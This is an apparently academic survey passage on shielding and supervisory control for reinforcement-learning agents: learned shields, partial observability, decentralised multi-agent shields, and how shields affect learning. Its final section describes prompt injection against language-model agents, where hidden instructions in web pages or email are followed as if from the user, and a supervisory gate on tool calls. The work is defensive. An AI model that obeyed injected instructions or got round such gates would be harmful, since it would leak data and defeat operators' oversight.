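Brorholt and colleagues could sample because they had a simulator. Several groups have recently tried to build shields from an agent's own experience instead. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces each unknown probability with a set of values that fit the data, and the shield must keep the agent safe for every value in the set.

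Suppose a robot has crossed a slippery tile 100 times and fallen twice. The best single estimate of the risk is 2 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. A shield with a risk limit of 5 per cent would allow the tile if it used the single estimate, but block it if it used the upper end of the interval. After 10,000 crossings and 200 falls, the interval narrows to about 1.7 to 2.3 per cent, so the shield can allow the tile. In the experiments of *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shields built on single estimates sometimes violated safety. The paper's own shield is safe with high confidence during and after learning, and restricts the agent less as the data improve.

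*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also bases a probabilistic shield on a learned Markov decision process. For continuous systems, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the equations of motion with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The designer must supply a safe backup policy in advance, as in the Simplex architecture.

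Other work takes the model from a simulator. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model from a simulated grid world with a single command, so the user need not write or read it. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, use simulated safe paths to choose among safe actions. They report that their method worked without further training despite differences between simulation and reality, but they tested it in grid worlds.

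A system can also check its model while it runs. Könighofer and colleagues describe two earlier methods. Pranger and colleagues' method updates the probabilities during operation and periodically computes a new shield. In Fulton and Platzer's method, the designers prepare several models in advance, each with a proof of safety, and the system uses incoming data to select among them. This second method can replace a wrong model with a better one only if the better one is among those prepared.

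### Does a learned shield only move the problem of trust?

Engineers trust a shield more than the agent because the shield is simple and comes with a proof. If the shield's model comes from data, the proof depends on something learned, and the shield seems open to the same doubt as the agent. Collecting the data is also a practical problem, because an agent that explores without protection may cause the accidents that the shield should prevent.

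Defenders of learned shields can answer that the shield has much less to learn than the agent. In PAC-MAN, it had to learn how the ghosts behave but not what the dots are worth. Engineers can also measure the uncertainty in an estimated probability and make the shield stricter when the uncertainty is high, which is much harder to do with the millions of parameters in a neural network. The shield can also start with very cautious limits and relax them as evidence accumulates, so that the agent is protected while it collects data.

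This answer is convincing when the model's structure is right and only its probabilities are unknown. If a robot has crossed a certain tile 100 times without falling, statistics still provide an upper limit on the risk of a fall there, but not on the risk from a state missing from the model, such as a forklift dropping its load. Confidence also has to hold for the whole model. If each of 1,000 separate estimates is 99 per cent reliable, about ten are likely to be wrong, so guaranteeing all of them together requires much wider intervals or much more data.

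The environment may also react to the shield. Drivers who notice that a shielded car always gives way may start to cut in front of it, and records of their earlier behaviour would then understate the danger. Adding more of those records would only narrow the uncertainty around the shield's probability estimates without correcting them.

Jansen, Könighofer, Brorholt and their colleagues ran their experiments in games or simulations, where they controlled the environment. A trial on physical machines would be more informative. Researchers could test the same robot with three shields, one using hand-written limits, one using learned ranges and one using single estimates, and state in advance how many violations each should allow. They would then change the load, the floor or the behaviour of other robots without adjusting the shields. They would have to count accidents during and after data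 collection, and record how often each shield blocked a safe action.

If the shield with learned ranges kept to its stated rate through changes nobody had prepared it for, the objection would be much weaker. Engineers would still have to supply the model's structure, and leave only the probabilities to learning, if the shield's violations came mainly from events missing from the model.

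## What can be enforced with partial sight, or by several enforcers at once?

An enforcer can use a model to determine what can follow from each state, but it must also work out which state the system is in. Nearly all the supervisors and shields described so far can observe everything they need to do this. In practice, some events have no sensor, and a robot's camera covers only part of the room. In 1988 two groups extended supervisory control to such cases: Lin and Wonham, and Cieslak, Desclaux, Fawaz and Varaiya. Shield researchers met the same difficulties more than thirty years later.

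### Histories that look alike

Ramadge and Wonham describe what a supervisor can see by a *projection* P, which erases the unseen events from a string. If two strings have the same projection, the supervisor cannot tell them apart and must make the same decision after both. A prefix-closed language K is *observable* if this never causes a conflict. For all strings s and s′ in K and every event σ:

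if P(s) = P(s′), sσ ∈ K and s′σ ∈ L, then s′σ ∈ K

Here L is again everything the plant can do. K is observable if any event σ permitted after one history is also permitted after every other history that looks the same to the supervisor, provided the plant can produce σ there. A supervisor with partial sight can achieve a nonempty, prefix-closed K exactly when K is both controllable and observable.

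A very small example shows what can go wrong. A worker may enter a robot's cell through a door without a sensor (event u), and the robot may start (event c). The supervisor can lock the door and can block the start, but it sees only the start. The door locks itself once the robot is running, so u can come before c but not after it. The plant can therefore generate four strings:

L = {ε, u, c, uc}

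The designer permits everything except uc, which would start the robot with the worker inside. This leaves K = {ε, u, c}, which is not observable because the supervisor cannot distinguish ε from u, yet the robot is allowed to start after ε but not after u.

The supervisor has two good ways to stay within K. It can block the robot and leave the door open, which gives {ε, u}, or it can lock the door and let the robot start, which gives {ε, c}. Allowing both events would make uc possible. Neither solution contains the other, so there is no single most permissive supervisor. With full sight, one always exists, because the union of controllable languages is controllable. Here, the union of these two observable languages is K, which is not observable.

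The designer could settle for any solution that cannot be enlarged, but Wonham and colleagues consider this little help because the designer of a large system would generally not know where to look for one.

Computation also becomes harder. An algorithm can test in polynomial time whether a given language is observable, but the supervisor may be very large because it must track the set of states the plant might be in. A plant with 20 states has over a million such sets. Tsitsiklis showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can construct the supervisor in general, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

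### Conditions that restore a best answer

Lin and Wonham also proposed a stricter condition, *normality*:

K = L ∩ P⁻¹(P(K))

The set P⁻¹(P(K)) contains every string that looks to the supervisor like some string in K. If K is normal, the supervisor can always tell from what it has seen whether the plant is still inside K. Unions of normal languages are normal, so every specification has a largest controllable and normal part. Computing this part can take exponential time in the worst case, but Wonham and colleagues report that the computation is often feasible.

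In exchange, the supervisor may disable only events it can see. In the robot cell, it therefore cannot block the door and must block the robot instead. The solution {ε, u} is now unique, but the designer gets it even if a running robot would have been more useful. In some other plants, the normal solution is empty even though a nonempty observable one exists.

Cai, Zhang and Wonham proposed *relative observability* in 2015 as a compromise. It compares strings that look the same to the supervisor within a fixed reference language, such as the whole specification, instead of only within K. Enlarging K then adds no new strings to the comparison, so unions preserve the property and a largest solution exists. The supervisor may also disable events it cannot see. In the robot cell the answer is still {ε, u}, because the reference language contains u even if the supervisor would have locked the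 door.

An example from Ramadge and Wonham's survey shows the difference between the two conditions. Two vehicles travel from station A to station B on a one-way track with four sections, and they must never be in the same section at the same time. Lights can hold a vehicle before sections 1, 2 and 4. Detectors report when a vehicle enters any section except section 2.

With full sight, the second vehicle could leave A as soon as the first entered section 2. Without a detector at the entrance to section 2, the supervisor has to wait until the first vehicle enters section 3. It can then let the second vehicle into section 1, but must hold it there with the light before section 2, since no light guards the entrance to section 3. A normal supervisor cannot use the light before section 2, because that would disable an event that no detector reports. It therefore keeps the second vehicle at A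 until the first has entered section 4.

| Supervisor | Second vehicle may leave A when the first enters | Joint states |
|---|---|---|
| Full sight | section 2 | 30 |
| Relative observability | section 3 | 28 |
| Normality | section 4 | 26 |

Ramadge and Wonham give the figures 30 and 26. The figure 28 comes from adding two states to the normal solution. In each, one vehicle waits in section 1 while the other is in section 3, and the two states differ only in which vehicle waits.

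### Several supervisors

A large plant may have several supervisors, each with its own sensors and its own events to disable. Cieslak and colleagues found the condition under which the supervisors can together achieve a given language, and Rudie and Wonham developed it in 1992 under the name *co-observability*. The condition requires that whenever an event must be disabled, at least one of the supervisors that can disable it can determine this from its own observations. With only one supervisor, the condition reduces to observability.

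Suppose a hoist can lift one load but not two. One supervisor sees only the east end, another sees only the west end, and either can block the lift. When both ends are loaded, each supervisor sees the same thing it would see if the only load were at its end, when lifting is allowed. If neither blocks the lift, the hoist is overloaded, and if either blocks it based on what it sees, the hoist can no longer lift a single load from that supervisor's end.

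This hoist needs a different rule for combining decisions, under which it runs whenever at least one supervisor clears it. Each supervisor can then clear the lift when its own end is empty, so the hoist runs with one load but not with two. This rule fails if the hoist is damaged and may run only when empty, because neither supervisor can rule out a load at the other end and so neither can clear a permitted run. The original rule, under which either supervisor can block the hoist, works in that case.

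Co-observability is testable in polynomial time but has the same drawbacks as observability: unions do not preserve it, so there may be no best solution, and constructing the supervisors can take exponential time. Letting the supervisors exchange messages might help, but Wonham and colleagues report that designing such messages is extremely difficult, because what one supervisor communicates affects what the others do, which in turn affects what needs communicating.

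The test for co-observability also requires the designer to specify exactly which language the supervisors should achieve. Designers more often want to know whether any group of supervisors can meet a specification without blocking the plant. When the supervisors have different observations, this question is *undecidable* in general, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Stavros Tripakis published a proof for decentralised control in 2004, and John Thistle published another in 2005. Pnueli and Rosner had found a similar limit for distributed reactive systems in 1990. An algorithm cannot answer the question by trying all supervisors up to some fixed size, because the supervisors may need any amount of memory.

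One practical alternative is to compute a central supervisor and then divide it up. In *supervisor localization*, which Cai and Wonham introduced in 2010, each component of the plant receives its own local controller and exchanges information about events with certain other components. Together, the local controllers allow exactly what the central supervisor allowed. This avoids searching for a decentralised solution, but the components must be able to communicate.

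### A shield with limited sensors

A learning agent often sees only part of its environment. In one test by Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, an agent has to reach an exit while evading a faster robot. It sees only nearby squares, but it can spend a turn scanning the whole grid instead of moving. The shield works with the *belief support*, the set of states in which the environment may currently be:

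1. Start with the set of possible initial states.
2. After each action and observation, form the set of states that the environment could have reached from the old set and that could have produced the observation.
3. Allow an action only if every set that might result is winning. A set is winning if some policy is certain to avoid the bad states and reaches the goal with probability 1.

The shield needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely each one is. If its only task is to avoid bad states, a conservative abstraction is enough. If the agent must be able to reach a goal, the abstraction's transitions must match the real ones exactly, because an extra one might make the goal appear reachable when it is not.

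The shield uses the goal as supervisory control uses marked states, to keep the agent out of dead ends, but it cannot make the agent go to the goal. Carr and colleagues prove that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying every allowed action.

In the pursuit test, the shield at one point blocks two of the agent's moves because the pursuer could be in too many places, and the agent scans the grid instead. Knowing the set of possible states isn't enough to keep an agent safe, since the set describes the past and not what an action may lead to. Agents given this set but no shield still made unsafe choices. An agent without a shield broke the safety rules in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes across six test environments, while the shielded agent never did.

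The robot cell has two best supervisors rather than one because the supervisor can disable an event that it cannot see. A shield for one agent sees every action the agent takes, so it sees every event that it can disable. Requiring normality therefore does not make the shield more restrictive, and the single most permissive shield allows exactly the actions that lead only to winning sets.

Deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Carr and colleagues computed all their shields within a few minutes, but their environments were small grids. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides the task into subproblems and reports keeping an agent safe in environments a hundred times larger than those other model-based methods could handle.

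### Central, factored and decentralised shields

The simplest way to shield several agents is to treat them as one. A central shield observes everything and approves or corrects their *joint action*, the combination of one action from each agent. The shield's size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents, and it has to communicate with all of them at every step.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) also proposes *factored* shields, each responsible for one part of the state space, such as one area of a map. To cross from one part to another, an agent requests to leave one shield and join the next. Unless both shields approve, the agent stays where it is and receives a penalty.

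The shields on either side of a border do not share information. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that they therefore reject crossings that would have been safe, and agents get stuck. Its method merges the shields of agents that come close to each other, so that the shields share information.

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes communication by splitting a central shield into one local shield per agent. Every combination of locally permitted actions must therefore be safe. Suppose two robots stand on either side of an empty square. A central shield can let either robot enter as long as the other waits. Local shields cannot enforce that condition, because neither has access to the other robot's next action, so they have to give one robot the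 right of way and make the other wait. As in the robot cell, there are two best answers, one for each robot that could be given priority.

The splitting algorithm starts with one safe joint action for each situation and then considers further actions for each agent in turn. It adds an action only if two conditions hold:

- Every joint action that this would make possible is safe.
- Each agent can still work out the shield's next state from what it observes.

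The result depends on the first joint action and on the order in which the algorithm considers the rest. Similarly, the designer of the robot cell has to choose between the door and the robot.

In tests with two agents on a grid, each agent had five actions, giving 25 joint actions. The central shield allowed 23.30 of them on average and the local shields 22.07. In a second test, where the agents had momentum, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81. These losses are small when averaged over all positions, but the restrictions fall mainly on positions where the agents are close together, which would be common in a crowded warehouse.

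The central shield for the grid took about five minutes to compute, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. Writing the model was harder, and Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had an accurate one.

### Agents that see different things

The 2022 method requires all agents to observe the same safety information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024), by the same three researchers, removes this requirement. In its smallest example, two agents each choose between actions a₀ and a₁. They have to choose the same action in one state and different actions in another, but only agent 1 can tell the states apart.

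If the shield restricts agent 1 to a₀, agent 2 has to adapt to the state, which it cannot see. If the shield instead restricts agent 2 to a₀, agent 1 can adapt and both are safe. The algorithm therefore has to assign the decision to the agent that has the information. With many states, there are too many possible assignments to try one by one. Melcer and colleagues translate the problem into a logical formula that is true exactly when the choices are compatible, then use a SAT solver to search for values that make it true.

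They tested the method on agents that see only adjacent squares and have to move at every step. Each agent has a flashlight that shows the other agent up to five squares away for one step and then needs time to recharge. The table gives the average reward on a grid of six by six squares:

| Recharge time | Local shields, no memory | Local shields, one step of memory | Central shield | No shield (violations per 100 episodes) |
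|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

The central shield always sees both agents, so the gap between it and the local shields measures the loss from limited sight. With one step of memory, this gap grows from about 10 points to 47 as the flashlight takes longer to recharge. Memory recovers much of the loss, because a recent sighting of the other agent narrows down where that agent can be one step later. The local shields prevented every collision, but with a slow flashlight and no memory they left the agents almost unable to do their task.

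On a larger, ten-by-ten grid, local shields with memory scored 57.2 and the central shield only 16.9. The central shield may make learning harder because it allows an action at one moment and blocks it at the next for reasons the agent cannot see. However, there were only ten runs, and the central shield's results varied widely.

### Contracts, memory and learned shields

Later methods try to recover some of the freedom that splitting takes away. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses *assume–guarantee reasoning*, where one agent's shield relies on guarantees about the behaviour of others. The guarantees have to follow a fixed order, because the argument would be circular if two agents relied on each other.

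*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the agents learn to choose among contracts that have been proved safe in advance. For example, two robots at an empty square could have two contracts, each giving a different robot the right of way, and learn which contract brings the higher reward. The agents then choose from experience instead of relying on the designer's arbitrary choice, though this does not produce a single most permissive shield.

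*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) presents shields that can take past interaction into account rather than reacting only to the current observation. The designer describes safe joint behaviour in a small formal language with choices and repetition. A program turns this description into a central shield and then into one local shield per agent.

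In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis learn the shield instead of requiring a model and a safety specification. They return to environments where every agent sees everything, so they do not yet combine learned shields with partial sight.

### Do the old limits matter in practice?

The older theory's influence on decentralised shields is partly documented. The 2022 paper by Melcer and colleagues cites Tripakis's undecidability proof and Pnueli and Rosner's result, and Tripakis is one of its three authors. Their 2024 paper also cites Thistle's proof and Ramadge and Wonham's 1987 paper, and describes shield synthesis as essentially a controller synthesis problem. Neither paper cites the work of Lin, Cieslak or Rudie on observability and co-observability, although both deal with the same problem, that histories which look alike can call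 for different decisions. Carr and colleagues cite no work on supervisory control, but they do cite a paper from reactive synthesis on games with imperfect information.

The undecidability results may matter less for these shields than the citations suggest, because undecidability arises only when shields may have unlimited memory. The 2024 shields decide from the current observation or a short, fixed history. A finite environment has only finitely many such shields, so an exhaustive search could in principle determine whether one exists. That search would take too long in practice. The algorithm is faster but misses some solutions, partly because it requires safe local choices in every state the central shield can reach, including states that the local shields would have avoided.

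To find out how often the limits matter in practice, researchers could take environments where a central shield exists but the algorithm fails to split it into local shields, then allow the local shields one more step of memory at a time. If nearly all the failures disappeared after a few steps, undecidability would have little practical importance. On very small grids, an exhaustive search could also distinguish cases where no local shields exist from cases where the algorithm missed them.

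Designers could also use the polynomial-time test for co-observability to check, before trying to split the central shield, whether local shields can reproduce it exactly. They would first have to rewrite simultaneous actions as a sequence of events, each hidden from the other agents until the next observation. If the test usually failed in crowded environments, designers would have a good reason to buy better sensors or a radio link instead of looking for a better algorithm.

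## Does enforcement help or hinder a learning agent?

A shield changes a learning agent's experience, and the agent changes its policy in response. The plants in supervisory control do not adapt to their supervisors in this way. If a supervisor stops a machine from starting a job, the machine can still do the same things the next day. A correct shield keeps a learning agent safe however its policy changes, but it may make the agent learn faster, learn more slowly or settle on a worse policy.

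A shield can help a learning agent by preventing disastrous trials. In many simulations a crash ends the episode, so an unprotected agent spends much of its early training restarting. A shield also reduces the number of action sequences the agent can explore. An agent with eight actions has 512 possible three-step sequences, but only 64 if the shield blocks half the actions at every step.

A shield can also reduce the agent's reward, because a conservative abstraction blocks some actions that would have been safe and increased the reward. The agent may miss useful information too. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) notes that unprotected agents sometimes learn more about the environment's behavior because they try unsafe actions. A post-posed shield can distort learning, since the agent observes the result of an action it didn't choose whenever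 the shield replaces its action. The agent may also learn a policy that works only while the shield is in place.

### Why a shielded agent can still converge

Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield need not prevent an agent from finding a best policy. When the environment is in state s and the shield in state q, the agent chooses an action a, the shield passes on either a or a replacement, and the environment and the shield move to new states. The probabilities of the next pair (s′, q′) depend only on the current pair and a. The pairs are therefore the states of a new Markov decision process, in which the shield's corrections are part of the environment's response. Any algorithm that converges for ordinary Markov decision processes also converges for this one.

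The argument requires the agent to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. Suppose the agent in the water tank observes only that the level is 50 litres. If the valve opened a second ago, the shield overrules the action "close", but two seconds later it would allow the same action at the same level. The agent cannot tell these situations apart unless it knows how much longer the valve must hold its setting.

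The agent does not need the shield's state when the rule concerns only the present moment, such as never touching a wall, and the current observation determines the state of the abstraction. Leaving the shield's state out is useful because a shield can have many states, and combining them with the environment's states gives the agent more situations to learn about.

The shield must also choose replacement actions by a fixed rule. The rule can be random, but its probabilities for a given state and proposed action must not change over time. A shield that engineers keep updating from new data doesn't meet this condition until the updates stop.

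Even when both conditions hold, the agent converges only to the best policy the shield permits, which may collect less reward than the best policy without a shield. The argument also gives no estimate of how long learning takes, and no convergence guarantee for algorithms that lack one without a shield, including many that use neural networks.

### Crediting a corrected action

When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the agent can learn about the replacement as usual, because it has observed the result. It is less clear what the agent should learn about the action it proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing the proposed action or giving it the same reward as the replacement.

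In the tank example, when the level is 95 litres and the valve is closed and free to change, the shield blocks "open" and keeps the valve closed. Suppose the heater always uses one unit of energy per second, so each step brings a reward of −1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The return from keeping the valve closed is then −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10. If the agent receives a punishment of −5 instead of −1 for proposing "open", it values that action at −5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −14. Under a preemptive shield, the agent never tries "open" at this level, so its estimate for that action stays at its initial value, often 0.

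| Treatment of "open" | Learned value of "open" | Learned value of "closed" | Choice without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | −14 | −10 | closed |
| Same reward as the replacement | −10 | −10 | either |
| Never tried, starting value 0 | 0 | −10 | open |

An agent that receives the replacement action's reward has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action, which earns the same reward as long as the shield corrects it. Punishment gives the agent a reason, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still include unsafe actions. The agent may never have proposed a certain unsafe action in a given state, and a neural network can be inaccurate in states it has rarely encountered. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training under either method. In this example, the preemptively shielded agent would do worst without its shield, because it rates the action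 it has never tried above the one it knows.

Corrections can also speed up learning. If the agent submits a ranked list of three actions and all of them are unsafe, it can update its estimates for all three and for the replacement action after a single step.

### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested these ideas on four kinds of task. In the first, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a nine-by-nine grid in a given order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The robot used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each state. It learned faster with a post-posed shield and ranked lists of three actions than without a shield. The unshielded robot reached the highest reward, but not when it received large penalties for unsafe actions.

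In a second grid, of 15 by 9 squares, another robot circled the centre. The only version of the agent to find the best path had a shield, submitted three actions at a time and received no penalties for corrections. The shielded agents that submitted one action at a time or received penalties settled on worse paths.

In the driving simulation, a car had to drive clockwise around a block without hitting a wall. It moved three pixels per step through an area of 480 by 480 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. A neural network chose among eight headings, and the shield observed which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

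The shield made no difference to learning in *Seaquest*, a computer game in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield made the submarine surface in time and stopped it from surfacing without divers while it had enough oxygen. The agent scored about as well with the shield as without it. These rules mainly affect when the submarine surfaces, so they probably left most of what the agent had to learn unchanged.

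In the water tank, Q-learning and a related algorithm, SARSA, both found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but considerably sooner with one.

These results show that a shield can speed up learning, but they are weak evidence about how often it does. Alshiekh and colleagues present learning curves without saying how many times they repeated each run, so some differences may be due to chance. In the grids, the shielded agent could also update up to four actions after one step, so some of its advantage may come from the extra updates rather than from avoiding danger.

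### A supervisor that preserves optimality

Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, adapts Ramadge and Wonham's theory to ask when an agent can obey a restriction and still learn the best policy for the unrestricted problem. Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A shield that always blocks the same action in the same state makes this impossible. Chen's supervisor can block an action on one visit to a state and allow it on another, depending on how the agent got there. In one of Chen's motivating examples, a wheeled robot with a faulty motor is more likely to break down if it turns right twice in a row.

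Let G be an automaton for the environment and K the prefix-closed language of permitted action sequences. K *covers* G if, for every non-goal state s and every action a, some sequence l leads to s and both l and la belong to K. Chen proves that a supervisor that achieves exactly K preserves optimality if and only if K covers G. An engineer can build the supervisor from the rule alone, but checking coverage in advance requires a known, deterministic environment.

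Chen illustrates the condition on a four-by-four grid, where the agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. Under one rule, it may not move right twice in succession. If it enters the second square of the top row by moving right, it cannot move right next. But it can also reach that square by going down, right and up, and then it may move right. Similar detours exist for the other squares, so this rule preserves optimality.

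Under another rule, the agent may move right only immediately after moving down. No downward move ends in the top row, so the agent can never move right there, and the rule fails the test. The agent can still reach the goal in six moves, the fewest possible, by alternating down and right. If every move carries the same penalty, the best route from the start is no worse under the rule. Chen's condition is about learning the value of every action in every state, which is more than an agent needs to find one good route.

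The condition also fails for many ordinary safety rules. If stepping forward from a cliff edge always destroys the robot, the shield must block that step however the robot got there. The designer then wants the best safe policy rather than the best unrestricted one. Even when the condition holds, the learned policy may break the rule, because moving right three times and then down three times is also a shortest route across the grid. Chen's result is therefore better suited to a temporary restriction on exploration, such as one that protects a robot until someone repairs its motor, than to a permanent safety rule.

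Chen assumes that the supervisor can disable every action, which makes every prefix-closed K controllable. The paper proposes an extension to uncontrollable actions but does not work it out. If moves to the right on the grid could not be blocked, no supervisor could enforce the rule against two in a row. In less extreme cases, a natural approach would be to compute the supremal controllable sublanguage of K and check whether it still covers the environment. To apply to the tank's shield, the theory would also have to include events that the agent does not choose, such as changes in the water level.

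### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of keeping an agent's actions safe. *Replacement* substitutes a random safe action or a fixed fallback for an unsafe proposal. *Projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal, as filters based on control barrier functions do. *Masking* lets the agent choose only among safe actions, as a preemptive shield does.

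The methods lead the agent to explore differently. Suppose a car has a wall on its left, and its policy chooses hard left half the time, slight left 30 per cent of the time and straight ahead 20 per cent. If only hard left is unsafe, the car will actually do the following:

| Method | Slight left | Straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 60% | 40% |
| Projection | 80% | 20% |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 55% | 45% |
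| Replacement by a fixed fallback, straight ahead | 30% | 70% |

Masking keeps the three-to-two ratio between the safe actions. Projection makes the car try slight left, the action nearest the danger, much more often. Random replacement spreads the unsafe choices evenly over the safe actions.

Masking is harder when actions are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues proposed a simple method that rescales the agent's full range of actions to fit the safe range. If the agent can choose any number from 0 to 10 and only 4 to 6 is safe, a proposal of 10 becomes 6. A proposal of 6 becomes 5.2, even though 6 was already safe. Changing safe actions would violate the minimum interference requirement for shields. The method also works only if the safe range and the full range have the same centre.

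They also compared four rules for what the agent learns after a correction:

| Rule | Proposed action | Executed action |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | reward received | no update |
| Adaption penalty | reward received plus a penalty | no update |
| Safe action | no update | reward received |
| Both | reward received plus a penalty | reward received |

Krasowski and colleagues tested five variants of common learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. They repeated each configuration with ten random seeds. All three methods prevented every safety violation, while the unprotected agents still committed some after their learning had levelled off. The protected agents received more reward at the start of training and converged about as fast as the unprotected ones or faster.

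On the quadrotor with the naive rule, replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking and relied less on the safety mechanism. Projection moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe range, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. A few bad proposals in a row can then leave the agent with almost no safe actions. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection program without a solution.

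Agents trained with the adaption penalty earned the highest reward and needed the fewest interventions under both replacement and projection, and they outperformed the average unprotected agent. Learning from the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. The harm was clearest for proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is an *on-policy* algorithm, so it assumes that its training data come from its current policy, but a random replacement may be an action that the policy would hardly ever have chosen.

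The success of penalties here seems to conflict with the larger grid in the 2017 experiments, where penalised agents found worse paths. In principle, a penalty for corrections should not change the best policy if the agent observes the shield's state, because the agent can avoid the penalty by choosing a safe action itself. The difference probably arises during exploration. A penalty may help a quadrotor learn to stay away from the edge of its safe range, but discourage a robot from exploring a good path that passes close to danger. Krasowski and colleagues warn that the penalty may need careful adjustment or fail in other environments.

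The survey's ranking of the three methods is also uncertain. It cites a 2021 driving study by Brosowsky and colleagues in which masking converged slightly faster than projection, and a 2022 study by Wang in which masking reached the goal less often. Wang's masked agent had only three actions, which may explain its poorer performance. Few of the 47 surveyed works tested physical machines, though one by Kochdumper and colleagues used projection on a small racing car.

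### Removing the shield after training

Krasowski and colleagues also measured how often trained agents still needed correction, which gives some indication of how they might behave without the safety mechanism. Over 30 test episodes with the pendulum, the intervention rate was zero to two decimal places for most combinations of algorithm, method and learning rule. The clearest exceptions were the two versions of PPO that used projection and learned only from the executed action, which the safety mechanism corrected in 76 and 28 per cent of steps. Their training included no updates for the unsafe actions they proposed, so it did little to discourage those actions.

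The agents that needed no correction might have managed without the safety mechanism, at least in the situations the test covered. But 30 episodes are too few to establish safety. Even if an agent proposes no unsafe action in any of them, the true rate could be nearly one episode in ten, at 95 per cent confidence. An agent that has always had protection may also have little experience of the states just outside the safe region, where its first uncorrected mistake could take it.

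Adding a shield late also worsens performance. In Brorholt and colleagues' cruise-control test, an agent trained with a shield had 39 per cent lower costs than one given its shield only after training.

### Separating the effects

Experiments often change several things at once. In the Snake tests by Könighofer and colleagues, for example, one agent had a shield throughout and the other had none, so the difference in wins cannot show whether the shield improved the learned policy or only prevented mistakes during play. Researchers could separate these effects by training agents with and without a shield and then testing each group both ways. The tests should include starting states near the edge of the winning region, where the agent's own choices matter most. Unshielded tests of physical machines would have to take place in a simulator or behind soft barriers.

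To test why shielded agents learn faster, researchers could give unshielded agents the same number of updates per step and let them continue from just before a crash instead of restarting the episode. If the shielded agents' advantage disappeared, it would have come from extra updates and fewer restarts, both of which an engineer can provide in a simulator without using a shield. If the advantage remained, the smaller search space would be the more likely explanation.

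The tests should also vary the learning rule, since the pendulum results suggest that the rule affects how much an agent depends on its shield. If agents trained with penalties stayed safe without a shield over many thousands of episodes, including those that began near unsafe states, engineers could use shields as a training aid for machines that cannot run one on board. If violations returned, engineers would have to keep the shield in the controller, and verify and maintain it, for as long as the machine is in use.

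## Can agents built on language models be supervised in this way?

A shield for a robot on a grid chooses among a few known moves. An agent built on a large language model acts by writing text, so nobody can list its possible outputs in advance. The software around the model, called its *harness*, recognises parts of the text as *tool calls*, such as requests to open a file, send an email or issue a refund. The harness carries out each call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. An enforcer can therefore ignore most of the text and check only the tool calls.

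*Prompt injection* gives developers a particular reason to distrust these agents. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) point out that a safety rule in the model's instructions is a weak defence because the attacker's text enters the same context window. They treat the model as untrusted and apply Ramadge and Wonham's theory to a gate between the model and its tools.

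| Supervisory control | Agent built on a language model |
|---|---|
| Plant | the model and everything its actions can affect, such as files, accounts and other programs |
| Controllable event | a tool call that passes through the gate |
| Uncontrollable event | a user's message, a tool's result, a reviewer's decision, an act of another program |
| Supervisor | the gate |
| Marked state | the task is complete, or the agent has handed it to a person |

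Refusing a tool call is usually safe, because the agent then does nothing. A simple monitor in Schneider's style is therefore enough for many policies. The gate has to plan ahead only when an earlier call has started something that the gate can no longer stop.

### One policy worked through

Suppose a company forbids its agent to send messages outside the company after reading a confidential file. As in Schneider's rule about files and messages, the automaton has two states, *clean* before the agent reads such a file and *exposed* afterwards.

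Suppose the agent can also turn on a program that copies its working folder to a client's computer from time to time. The folder contains a copy of every file the agent opens. The gate can refuse the calls that turn this program on and off, but it can't prevent the copying while the program is on, so the copying is an uncontrollable event. Under the policy, copying the folder after the agent has read a confidential file counts as sending a message outside the company.

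| Sequence | Gate that checks only the next step | Supervisor that plans ahead |
|---|---|---|
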